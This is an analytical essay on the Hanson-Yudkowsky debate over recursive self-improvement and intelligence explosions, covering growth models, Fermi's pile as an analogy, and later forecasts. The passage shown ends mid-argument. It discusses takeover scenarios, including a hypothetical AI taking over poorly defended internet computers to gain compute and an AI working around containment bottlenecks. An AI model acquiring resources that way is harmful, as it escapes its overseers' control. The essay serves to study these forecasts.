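# Is recursive optimisation the main force in the world, or an oversimplified abstraction?

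## The question and the ideas it rests on

In recursive optimisation, a process makes improvements that increase its own power to make more. A laboratory does this on a small scale when it builds a faster computer and then uses it to design the next one. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that optimisation explains the largest gains in capability since life began, and that an AI able to redesign itself would soon far surpass human ability. Others believe that this account omits most of what makes capability grow, and that economists already have better tools for describing growth.

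The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson gave the disagreement its best-known form in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their blog posts ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability). Yudkowsky saw history as the work of a few processes that produce good designs, chiefly natural selection and the human brain, and expected a self-improving AI to be unlike anything before it. In the same history, Hanson saw an economy that grows at a roughly steady rate for a long time and then shifts to a faster one. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) counted four such shifts: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated that after the next shift the economy would double every week to every month, but he expected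 many people and firms to share in the growth, with "only a moderate amount of inequality" between those who started early and everyone else.

The two men counted farming as a major innovation for different reasons. Hanson judged that it had raised the growth rate by about as much as the arrival of humans or of industry. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations, but he included it after Hanson raised it. His reasons were that farming fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, so many more brains could work on finding improvements, and that its surpluses later supported the cities where people invented writing.

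### Optimisation processes and their two levels

An optimisation process is anything that reliably finds rare, good outcomes in a large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky explained the idea with a car. If all its parts, or all its atoms, were jumbled at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind. Working cars are a tiny share of the possible arrangements, yet engineers routinely build them.

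Yudkowsky measures the power of an optimisation process, in bits, by how small a target it can hit. If only one possibility in 2ⁿ is at least as good as the one the process found, the process has done n bits of optimisation. Forty bits is one possibility in about a trillion, so a person drawing at random would need about a trillion samples on average to find one that good.

"Good" here means high in some ranking. A traveller ranks cars by how well they travel. Natural selection ranks organisms by how well they copy themselves, and nobody needs to have that ranking in mind for the process to work. The definition therefore covers a human designer, a chess program and evolution alike. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) builds on it to define intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look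 at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also conceded that the size of the target a process hits does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe, such as population or output, which makes the idea hard to check against the historical record.

It is also not always obvious what counts as optimisation. In the debate, Yudkowsky contrasted stars with the first molecules that copied themselves. A star that burns for a long time does not make the next star more likely to do so, whereas a molecule that copies itself well, with occasional errors, leaves variants that may copy themselves better still, and so starts a search that builds on its own successes. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, thought the contrast needed more rigour, since stars too form gradually out of what came before them. A later essay, *The Ground of Optimization*,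 defines optimisation differently. It treats the optimiser and the thing it optimises as one physical system, which moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed. A building crew and a half-finished house would qualify, because the crew would replace the roof if a storm took it off.

Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, depends on distinguishing the optimiser from its product. He calls the product the object level and the process that improves it the meta level. In biology before humans, a cat belongs to the object level. The meta level is natural selection, a simple cycle in which organisms mutate and those that reproduce best leave the most descendants. Yudkowsky pointed out that a cat's anatomy is far more complicated than this cycle. A cat's brain learns, but the learning is lost when the cat dies and adds nothing to the process that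 makes cats. Evolution can produce better cats for millions of years without changing how natural selection works.

Sometimes a product changes the process that made it. Sexual reproduction arose through natural selection and then altered how selection works, because organisms could now combine genes from two parents. In human history, each discovery opens the way to others, but the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed much the same since the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code would be both the process and its product, and Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion starts from that difference. It is not always clear whether a change affects the process itself. Yudkowsky called it "a matter of taste" whether the first cells changed how selection works or only gave it richer material.

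### Abstractions

An abstraction is a description that leaves out some details to make a prediction from the rest. Hanson gave the example of a hammer. Calculating how much energy it delivers requires its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy that goes into recoil. Estimating how hard it is to carry around in a tool kit requires only its volume and mass. For judging the danger of holding it up in a lightning storm, the relevant details are that it is long and conducts electricity. Hanson argued that none of these descriptions is deeper than the others, since each is useful for some purposes and not for others.

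Yudkowsky replied that people choose such descriptions by picturing causes. Volume and mass seem sufficient for the tool kit until someone imagines a thin pin ten feet long, which has little of either and still will not fit. He also separated two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to know that other people who drank it died, which requires a set of similar cases. The other is to know what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles, which works even for someone who has never seen anyone drink it. Because this second method requires only that the parts be familiar, it can tell us something about an event with no precedent, provided the chemistry is right.

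Every forecast rests on an abstraction, because no future event repeats a past one in every detail and the forecaster has to decide which features will carry over. A forecaster who extends a trend line keeps one quantity and drops whatever produced it. One who reasons from causes has to leave some out. Psychologists call a forecast from the statistics of similar cases an "outside view" and a forecast from the details of the case at hand an "inside view". In a comment on the post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson described these as points on a continuum. He wrote that they differ in the sort of abstraction they use, and that the question is how well grounded that abstraction is.

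The choice of how to describe history determines much of a forecast about AI in advance. Forecasters who describe history by population and resource use will group self-improving AI with farming and industry, whose benefits spread widely. Those who describe it by the search for good designs will group AI with the origin of life, when one small chemical system became the ancestor of everything alive. Yudkowsky complained that applying the single word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He had a point, though his own grouping favours his conclusion just as much.

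### From Good's argument to the debate

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed the idea of an explosion before either man did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He left open whether the outcome would be utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good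 thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good's steps don't specify how large each improvement is or how hard it is to reach. A machine may be able to design a better successor, but if each improvement is smaller or harder to reach than the last, the sequence slows down. Good called the explosion unquestionable. Yudkowsky accepts the general idea but remarked that many people have since questioned it, and he treats the size of the returns as the open problem.

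Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about the question in June 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, and returned to it at length in November and December. By Hanson's summary, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". They debated the question again, live, on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, where Yudkowsky asked whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution. The audience voted on whether the first groups to reach an intelligence explosion would dominate more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people said yes and 40 said no. Afterwards, both counts fell, to 32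 and 33, mainly because many people had become undecided.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the collected posts and the transcript in 2013. In a review titled *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom (2013) traced much of the dispute to habits of reasoning. In his view, Hanson prefers to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky combines explanations of how things work to deduce something nobody has yet seen. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing but said he did not know who was right.

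The question matters again because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. So researchers can begin to measure a feedback loop that was only hypothetical in 2008.

### Three claims that come apart

This prediction combines three separate claims: that recursion is the main driver of capability, that it will become explosive in AI, and that the explosion will end with one system or group in lasting control of everyone else.

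Recursion could be the main driver without causing explosive growth. Suppose engineers improve an AI by 10 points on some scale of ability. The AI uses that improvement to find another worth 8 points, then one worth 6.4, and so on, each four fifths the size of the one before. The total gain approaches a limit of 50 points. The AI's own efforts supply 40 of those, so recursion accounts for most of the gain.

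An intelligence explosion does not require recursion to have dominated the past. Yudkowsky described history so far as mostly "nonrecursive optimization", in which one thing optimises another. His forecast depends on AI being different. Weak recursion in the past therefore does not refute him, but it leaves him with few past cases from which to judge how strong recursion in AI will be.

The argument from explosion to takeover needs further premises about who gets the gains. In 2008 Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the past series of growth speed-ups would not continue roughly as before, which implies that he thought another great speed-up at least as likely as not. Yet he put the chance that a single hand-programmed AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. At the 2011 debate,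 an audience member asked about software copies of human brains that run twenty times faster than the originals. Hanson answered that if no team could run them more cheaply than its rivals, the whole economy would grow faster and no one group would pull ahead. In closing, he granted that growth could be very quick on a world scale and asked, "how local will it be?"

Speed affects the answer because a slower explosion gives other people time to react. Yudkowsky held that his argument would survive even if the explosion took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before, which shifted the argument to secrecy, a question that no theory of optimisation settles.

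A takeover does not have to be a disaster either. Yudkowsky hoped for an intelligence explosion in an AI whose designers had guaranteed that its values would stay fixed through every change it made to itself. Hanson objected that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war against them, even if its values were kind.

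## The case for a recursive explosion

An engineer who builds a bridge relies on knowledge of gravity and steel. That knowledge came from science, people invented science with their brains, and those brains evolved by natural selection. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and the posts that followed it, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people have improved every stage of this chain except the brain. An AI able to redesign itself could improve that stage too, and he expected this to make an enormous difference.

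### Five layers of optimisation

Yudkowsky divided the chain into five layers, which add detail to the distinction between the meta level and the object level.

| Layer | What it covers | In humans | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI |
| Cognitive | The basic machinery of thought | Brain circuits | Core algorithms |
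| Metaknowledge | How to find things out | Science, mathematics, specialisation | Research methods |
| Knowledge | Facts and skills | How much weight steel can support | Facts and skills |
| Object | A particular problem | Building a bridge | Any task, including redesigning its own algorithms |

A change in one layer affects all the layers below it. A better theory of steel improves many bridges, and a better scientific method improves theories of every kind. A better brain would improve all of these at once. Yudkowsky admitted that the boundaries between layers are partly arbitrary, but the argument depends only on their broad order.

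In human history the lower layers have often helped one another. Farming solved an object-level problem, and its surpluses let some people specialise, which changed how people made discoveries. None of this allowed anyone to rewire a brain. Yudkowsky considered one possible exception, the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that some populations became more patient and hard-working between 1200 and 1800. He argued that even if Clark was right, this would have been a small adjustment to existing brain machinery, with nothing new added.

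He also thought that people underrate the cognitive layer because they cannot watch it at work. Someone looking at a tree knows what they see but not how their visual cortex produces the image. To find out what different circuitry does, they have to look at another species, such as the chimpanzee. Early AI programmers gave their systems large stores of facts without the underlying ability to learn from and use them, and the systems achieved little. Both examples support the claim that the cognitive layer is powerful, but they don't show how hard that layer is to improve.

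An AI could improve itself through an ordinary programming task. Writing a chess program for a programmer leaves the AI unchanged. But if the programmer asks for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than method X, which the AI itself uses, the AI can install the new method in its own code. The object layer, where it works on tasks, then becomes the metacognitive layer, where it improves its own thinking. The AI will have a better memory for every later task, including its next attempt to improve its memory.

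### What reinvestment does to a growth curve

Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate what happens when a process's output is fed back into it. A $10,000 bond that pays 5% a year gives its owner $500 annually. An owner who spends each payment will have received $25,000 after 50 years, and the bond will still pay $500 a year. An owner who uses every payment to buy more bonds will have about $115,000 of them after 50 years, paying about $5,700 a year.

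In the first case, the total received, y, depends only on the time passed, t, so y = f(t) = mt, where m is the yearly payment. In the second, the rate at which y grows, dy/dt, depends on y itself, so dy/dt = f(y) = my, where m is now the interest rate. With a starting amount of 1, the solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky uses the phrase "adding a recursion" for this change in the function's input from the time passed to the progress already made.

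In a strong recursive loop, adding to the total visibly raises the rate of growth. A single reinvestment does not create one. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys one $10,000 bond, and his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he bought $100 of bonds every year regardless of his income, a gift of $10,000 would still make no lasting difference to what he earned. Investing 0.1% of all his income would create a true loop, but a weak one that any stronger process would outpace. The loop would be strong if he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, because his holdings would then grow by 4% a year.

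Yudkowsky applied this test to Moore's Law, the trend for computing power to double about every 18 months. A commenter had argued that the trend was already recursive, because chip engineers design new chips on computers. Yudkowsky imagined restricting Intel's chip engineers to computers from 1998, which were then ten years old, or giving them computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn how they worked. If computing power were the main limit on their research, the old computers would slow progress drastically and the new ones might speed it up tenfold. He guessed that the doubling time would change only to about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones, since Intel probably spent much more on salaries and factories than on computers for research. These numbers are not evidence, because he had no inside knowledge and invited anyone at Intel to correct him, but the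 test replaces an argument about the word "recursive" with a question that an experiment could answer.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

To illustrate a strong feedback loop, Yudkowsky imagined chip researchers who were software copies of human minds, running on the chips they designed. When the chips become twice as fast, the researchers think twice as fast. He also assumed that the rest of the economy runs on the same chips, and that robots give the researchers hands and senses that speed up at the same rate.

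Suppose each doubling of the researchers' thinking speed takes 18 months of work as they experience time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months of work in 9 calendar months. The third doubling takes 4.5 months and the fourth 2.25. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 36 calendar months.

The researchers would do better still if they could benefit from each small improvement at once, without waiting for a full doubling. Let y be the months of research they have experienced and t the months on the calendar. After y months of research they run at 2^(y/18) times their original speed. That speed is also the rate at which they accumulate experience:

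dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The solution is t = (18/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−y/18)), where ln 2 is about 0.69. As y grows, 2^(−y/18) approaches zero and t approaches 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. In theory, the researchers complete an infinite amount of work before then.

Yudkowsky did not think this could happen, because physics limits how much computation anyone can do in a finite time. He called the scenario unrealistic, and not very interesting because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. He used it to show how much a strong loop changes the curve. If the researchers were already running 64 times faster than people and chip progress stalled for ten years of their time, only about eight weeks would pass outside. If someone gave them chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would progress 64 times faster in calendar time. He guessed that the same chips would have saved Intel's real engineers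 a month.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that 18 months of thought always produces a doubling. Moore's Law relates progress to calendar time. Yudkowsky argued that thought and experiment cause progress, not the passing of time, so the same curve should hold for research time. But he also suggested that Intel might have spent whatever each new doubling required. In that case, a fixed group of researchers would need more and more thought for each one. If every doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, the calendar times would be 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the whole series would take 72 months. If every doubling took twice as much work, the extra speed would cancel the extra work, and every doubling would take 18 months. With any steeper rise, progress would slow down. Later researchers express this balance as the returns to research, r, with 1 as the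 dividing line between acceleration and slowdown.

Manufacturing could also limit the speed of the loop. Suppose each new generation of chips takes an extra month to make, however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 19, 10 and 5.5 months, and eventually about a month each. A millionfold gain arrives after about 56 months, compared with 36 without the delay, and the curve never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) generalises this delay as the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the loop. Growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than recent models based on economics implied. The paper also describes a neglected class of curves that grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching such a date. The lack of an infinity does little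 to weaken Yudkowsky's case, however, because a technology that doubled every month would still leave people very little time to respond.

### Two meanings of "recursive"

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky used "recursive" in two ways. Sometimes it seemed to mean a loop in which two things help each other grow. Such loops are common, and Hanson pointed out that many do not make growth accelerate. At other times it seemed to mean acceleration itself, or the change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y). It therefore remains open whether an AI that is recursive in the first sense would accelerate, and whether a given AI would be recursive in the second sense at all.

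Yudkowsky replied that "recursion" describes the difference between a system whose accumulated output does not affect its rate of progress and a version of that system whose output sets the rate. He distinguished this from a loop of growth factors and from acceleration. He accepted that adding a recursion need not produce an explosion, since a process with flat or bounded output can stay stuck for a very long time.

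This reply removes the ambiguity in the mathematics, but Hanson also objected, rightly, that identifying a loop does not show how strong it is. Yudkowsky had described the tools of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart as not recursive enough, which makes sense only if recursion comes in degrees. Hanson asked where a "fractional" effect ended and a "tremendous" one began. He also found the chip example very stark, because it left out factors that even the simplest growth models include.

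### Fermi's pile and the multiplication factor

Yudkowsky took his measure of strength from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and eventually dies out if k is below 1.

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team completed layer 57 with rods in place to absorb neutrons, and on 2 December they pulled the last rod out in stages. After each stage, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 pm Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing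 about 16,000-fold, until he shut the pile down.

The value of k was 1.0006. At 0.9994, one split would have led on average to a chain of about 1,700 splits and then stopped. A tiny change in k can therefore determine whether a reaction ends or continues until something intervenes. But a loop just below the threshold can still multiply its input many times over, so a lot can happen even if k stays below 1.

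Yudkowsky later added that about 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile appeared after a delay, when fragments of the split atoms decayed. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than the delayed neutrons allowed. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster for the same k.

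For an AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. Yudkowsky warned that the comparison with neutrons is inexact, because a neutron does the same thing every time, while an AI has to find something new, and discoveries have no common unit. He thought one could still average over them. But k could fall as the AI used up the easy improvements, or rise as it became able to find harder ones. The delay between improvements would also vary, from minutes for a change to the AI's code to years for a new chip factory.

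### "Flatline or FOOM"

By December 2008 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements early, as a program that speeds up its own code does after one round, or to race ahead in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He based this on how each layer of optimisation had improved the next. Brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace under roughly constant natural selection, and technology then grew exponentially or a little faster while brains stayed constant. In a self-improving AI, the output of this whole chain would set the rate at which the mind itself improved. He thought progress would stay moderate only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

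He allowed for two exceptions, though he thought both unlikely. The curves might change drastically just beyond the range that history covers, or intelligent design might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

We can test whether the keyhole is narrow with a simple model. In the model, an AI's ability y grows at a rate proportional to y^p, where p measures how strongly extra ability speeds up further improvement. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

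| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a roughly thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

Values of p just above and just below 1 give similar progress at first. Over the first thousandfold gain, 0.9 and 1.1 differ by less than a factor of two. The difference becomes enormous only in the very long run, because any value above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time and any value below it does not. Every value from 0.5 to 1 gives continued progress without an explosion, so feedback by itself does not have to lead to either a flatline or an explosion.

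The timescale strengthens Yudkowsky's position. If the first doubling took a day, even p = 0.5 would give a thousandfold gain in 75 days, which people would experience as an explosion. There is no obvious reason why software would improve at a pace that suits humans. The argument therefore depends on rounds of improvement being quick and returns not falling too steeply. The equations cannot establish either of these facts about AI, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that such equations could describe a real self-improving system.

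His reading of history also has a gap, which he partly noticed himself. In a postscript he withdrew his statement that human knowledge grows exponentially. He wrote that resources grow exponentially because people reinvest them, but he was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. If growing resources account for much of the exponential trend, a constant number of minds would have produced a slower curve, and feeding that curve back into itself would give a weaker result.

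Yudkowsky said what would count against his theory. It allowed programmers to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he would have counted that partly as evidence against it. It ruled out an AI improving itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. It also ruled out programmers pushing an AI past that level while it kept improving smoothly, without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off a recursive explosion.

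### Other sources of sudden jumps

Recursion was only one of the reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting sudden gains. Another was the cascade, in which one development leads to a different one, as farming led to writing through trade and records of debt. He doubted that the larger farming population had sped up discovery in proportion. He gave more credit to specialists, because one person who studies a subject for life may achieve more than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. Hanson found it implausible that writing was the main cause of faster growth. He thought specialisation was a better candidate, but still found it hard to see how it could explain the change.

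A cycle is a more regular kind of cascade, in which the same step repeats and its output becomes its next input, as in Fermi's pile. An insight makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolved the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they had so many special rules that general addition would have given them no advantage. A person who understands addition needs none of those rules. But insights do not repeat like a cycle, since nobody can follow Newton's steps again and get a calculus twice as powerful. Hanson replied that insights probably vary greatly in scope, with many small ones and a few large ones. If so, progress would usually be gradual and large jumps would be rare.

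Yudkowsky considered an understanding of AI itself the most important insight. He expected the fastest part of an explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook and not just its own code.

A sudden supply of computing power could have a similar effect. Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already thought of. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger supply, so each one might lead to more further improvements than it would have before. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a nuclear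 pile that is just below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. How much computing power the AI could gain depends on how much its developers have left unused and how well other people guard theirs.

The search for improvements may also be uneven, with a long run of easy gains followed by a hard stretch, or the reverse, which Yudkowsky called "roughness". His last factor was "magic", meaning achievements that people at an earlier stage could not have imagined. Victorians asked about the future would have described flying machines but not nanotechnology, even though they were the same species as the people who later thought of it. A smarter mind might find shortcuts that no human forecaster can list. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but not a way to tell whether an explosion would take a week or ten years.

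Cascades, insights and windfalls can all produce a jump without strong recursion. They make a sudden rise in AI ability more likely, but they also mean that such a rise would not by itself show that recursion had caused it.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the argument as a problem about investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more thinking to invest in the next round. Yudkowsky called the gain from each round the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier framed the central issue in a similar way, asking whether a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

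Yudkowsky described three possible answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more effort. If investing w units of thought returns the natural logarithm of w, a million units return about 14. Adding those 14 units to the next investment increases its return by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In this world, a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve far less than he did, because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and millions of such machines would accomplish little more than one.

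In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AIs take over a growing share of mental work, and growth speeds up gradually. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the account was fair.

The third answer is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 even for improvements the AI can make immediately, such as rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. For comparison, k in a nuclear explosion might be about 2.3. Yudkowsky thought AI would follow this path because, as he had argued in 2008, no past discovery had let people redesign their own brains.

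He also explained why a growing AI would be harder to contain than a reactor. The uranium in a reactor does not push an absorbing rod back out, but a capable AI that ran short of one resource would look for a substitute or a way around the shortage, as firms do. This weakens any forecast that relies on a single bottleneck, though a substitute may not exist.

Yudkowsky describes the three answers as points on a spectrum, which leaves more room for intermediate answers than "flatline or FOOM" did. He wanted people on each side to state their curves precisely, so that historical evidence could rule out some curves. He did not think anyone could calculate the date of an explosion.

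Others have since divided the loop into stages or parts. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the account of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a "crossover" after which an AI does much of the work of improving itself. Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff but did not rule out a slow one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, which run at very different speeds.

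### Yudkowsky's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has always been most confident about AI at the highest levels of ability. In a 2021 discussion, he was sure that an AI well above von Neumann's level would go on to undergo an intelligence explosion, but less sure the lower the starting point. He also acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalised much earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson, with systems becoming broadly capable before they could redesign themselves.

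The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's more recent case puts less weight on recursion. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, argued that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, and that systems as general as humans would probably lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability. They pointed out that Go programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at human ability, but weaker evidence for an explosion through self-redesign, because the programs improved by playing, using learning algorithms that human engineers had designed.

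The idea of a threshold has survived almost unchanged. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They accept that the length of the tasks AI can complete has followed a roughly exponential curve, but again use nuclear fission to argue that a smooth trend can still have violent results. In a retrospective on the book's first year, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) described coding agents that could automate hours of software work.

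Such agents bring the object layer closer to the layer that designs the mind, since AI developers can use them to build new AI. We can't infer from their arrival whether k is above 1. A smooth rise in ability could come from human researchers and growing budgets, with AI adding only a little, or from a feedback loop close to that threshold. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to vary how much help researchers at an AI laboratory get from AI and measure how much their progress speeds up or slows down, much as Yudkowsky proposed for Intel.

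## The case that the optimiser picture leaves out what drives growth

An experiment that varied how much AI helps a laboratory's researchers would measure the strength of one feedback loop. Hanson objected that an economy contains dozens of such loops. He thought Yudkowsky had picked out one and ignored the other sources of growth and the forces that slow growth down. He accepted that an AI could help to improve itself, but he saw nothing unusual in one kind of progress making another easier.

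### Growth through many channels

Hanson's December 2008 post *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* gives four examples. A larger population has more people to invent things. Cheaper transport lets industries serve wider markets and so produce on a larger scale. Tougher equipment lets people farm, mine and settle in more places. Cheaper information storage lets firms study and reward more of what they do.

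Such gains can further improve whatever produced them. When transport improves, people trade over longer distances, so more of them can specialise. Some specialise in transport, which improves it further. Economies with many such loops have usually grown at a steady exponential rate, with rare jumps to a faster one.

In a 2023 restatement of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson argued that growth is this steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. If a year's growth came from 100,000 separate improvements, one that was a hundred times more valuable than the average would supply only a thousandth of the total. He still expected another great speed-up sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continued, with a transition lasting about a decade.

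This account treats self-improving AI as one more channel among many. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would connect the end of the chain to a point near its start: "instead of evolution making minds, there are minds making minds." Hanson answered that the transport loop was once new too. Yudkowsky's loop differs from that one because better roads didn't change people's brains, but a new kind of loop can still be weak.

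A strong loop can also produce steady growth if something else holds it back. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would lose little by working on ten-year-old computers, but Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree. If Harris was right, chip design had contained a strong loop for decades, in which better computers helped engineers design better chips, and the result was the regular doubling of Moore's Law.

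### Thousands of small insights

Hanson also disagreed about what a capable mind consists of. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 Overcoming Bias post responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. In his view, brains and computers do these tasks by combining "modules", parts that each do a particular job. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better across that range needs better versions of thousands of them, so improving a single module would not be enough.

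He imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the city square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places to use them.

In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture (a system's overall design) do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later paragraph in which Hanson gives fifteen arguments, including that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader complained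 that the works Hanson cited gave much weaker support than his wording implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

A commenter on the 2014 Overcoming Bias post argued that one new idea can reorganise what already exists. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths by getting doctors to wash their hands, which needed no new tools. Malcolm McLean changed world trade by treating the container, rather than the cargo inside it, as the thing to transport. These are fair examples of a single insight with wide effects, but container shipping also needed new cranes, ships and ports, the sort of detail Hanson had in mind.

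AI has developed in a way that fits neither man's picture well. In 2014 Hanson thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which was far too slow. Training one large network also gave it a broad range of skills, so developers did not have to write thousands of modules by hand. Hanson's emphasis on detail has held up better. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), published in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the later stages of training as messy work that depends on data and intuition. He said his team was lucky to find, while building a model called Tülu 3, that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning.

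An AI with full access to its own code would still have to know what to change. Yudkowsky thought human thinking had plenty of visible flaws to correct. Scientists chase false leads and cling to silly ideas, and he guessed that fixing such faults would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The flaws evolution left in human thinking suggest that better designs exist, but not that anyone can find many of them quickly.

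He had made a similar comparison with cities. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one comment mentioned New Songdo, a South Korean city planned from scratch. Its builders could raise the money and keep much of the gain from a wise investment, but "we just don't know how to make dramatically better cities". Unlike a city planner, an AI can test a change on a copy of itself and discard the failures. Natural selection produced brains by trial and error, without any understanding. Lack of wisdom is therefore a serious obstacle only if each trial is slow or expensive, or if the tests fail to measure what matters.

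### The hockey-stick argument

Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements or race ahead, with only a narrow range of possibilities in between. Hanson compared this argument to the business plans of dot-com companies, which forecast slow sales at first and then a steep rise. He imagined founders who analyse many models of demand for their product. In almost all of them, demand either grows slowly and the investors lose most of a million dollars, or grows fast and they soon make billions. The founders conclude that the venture is worth backing even if the fast-growth models have only a 0.1% chance of being right.

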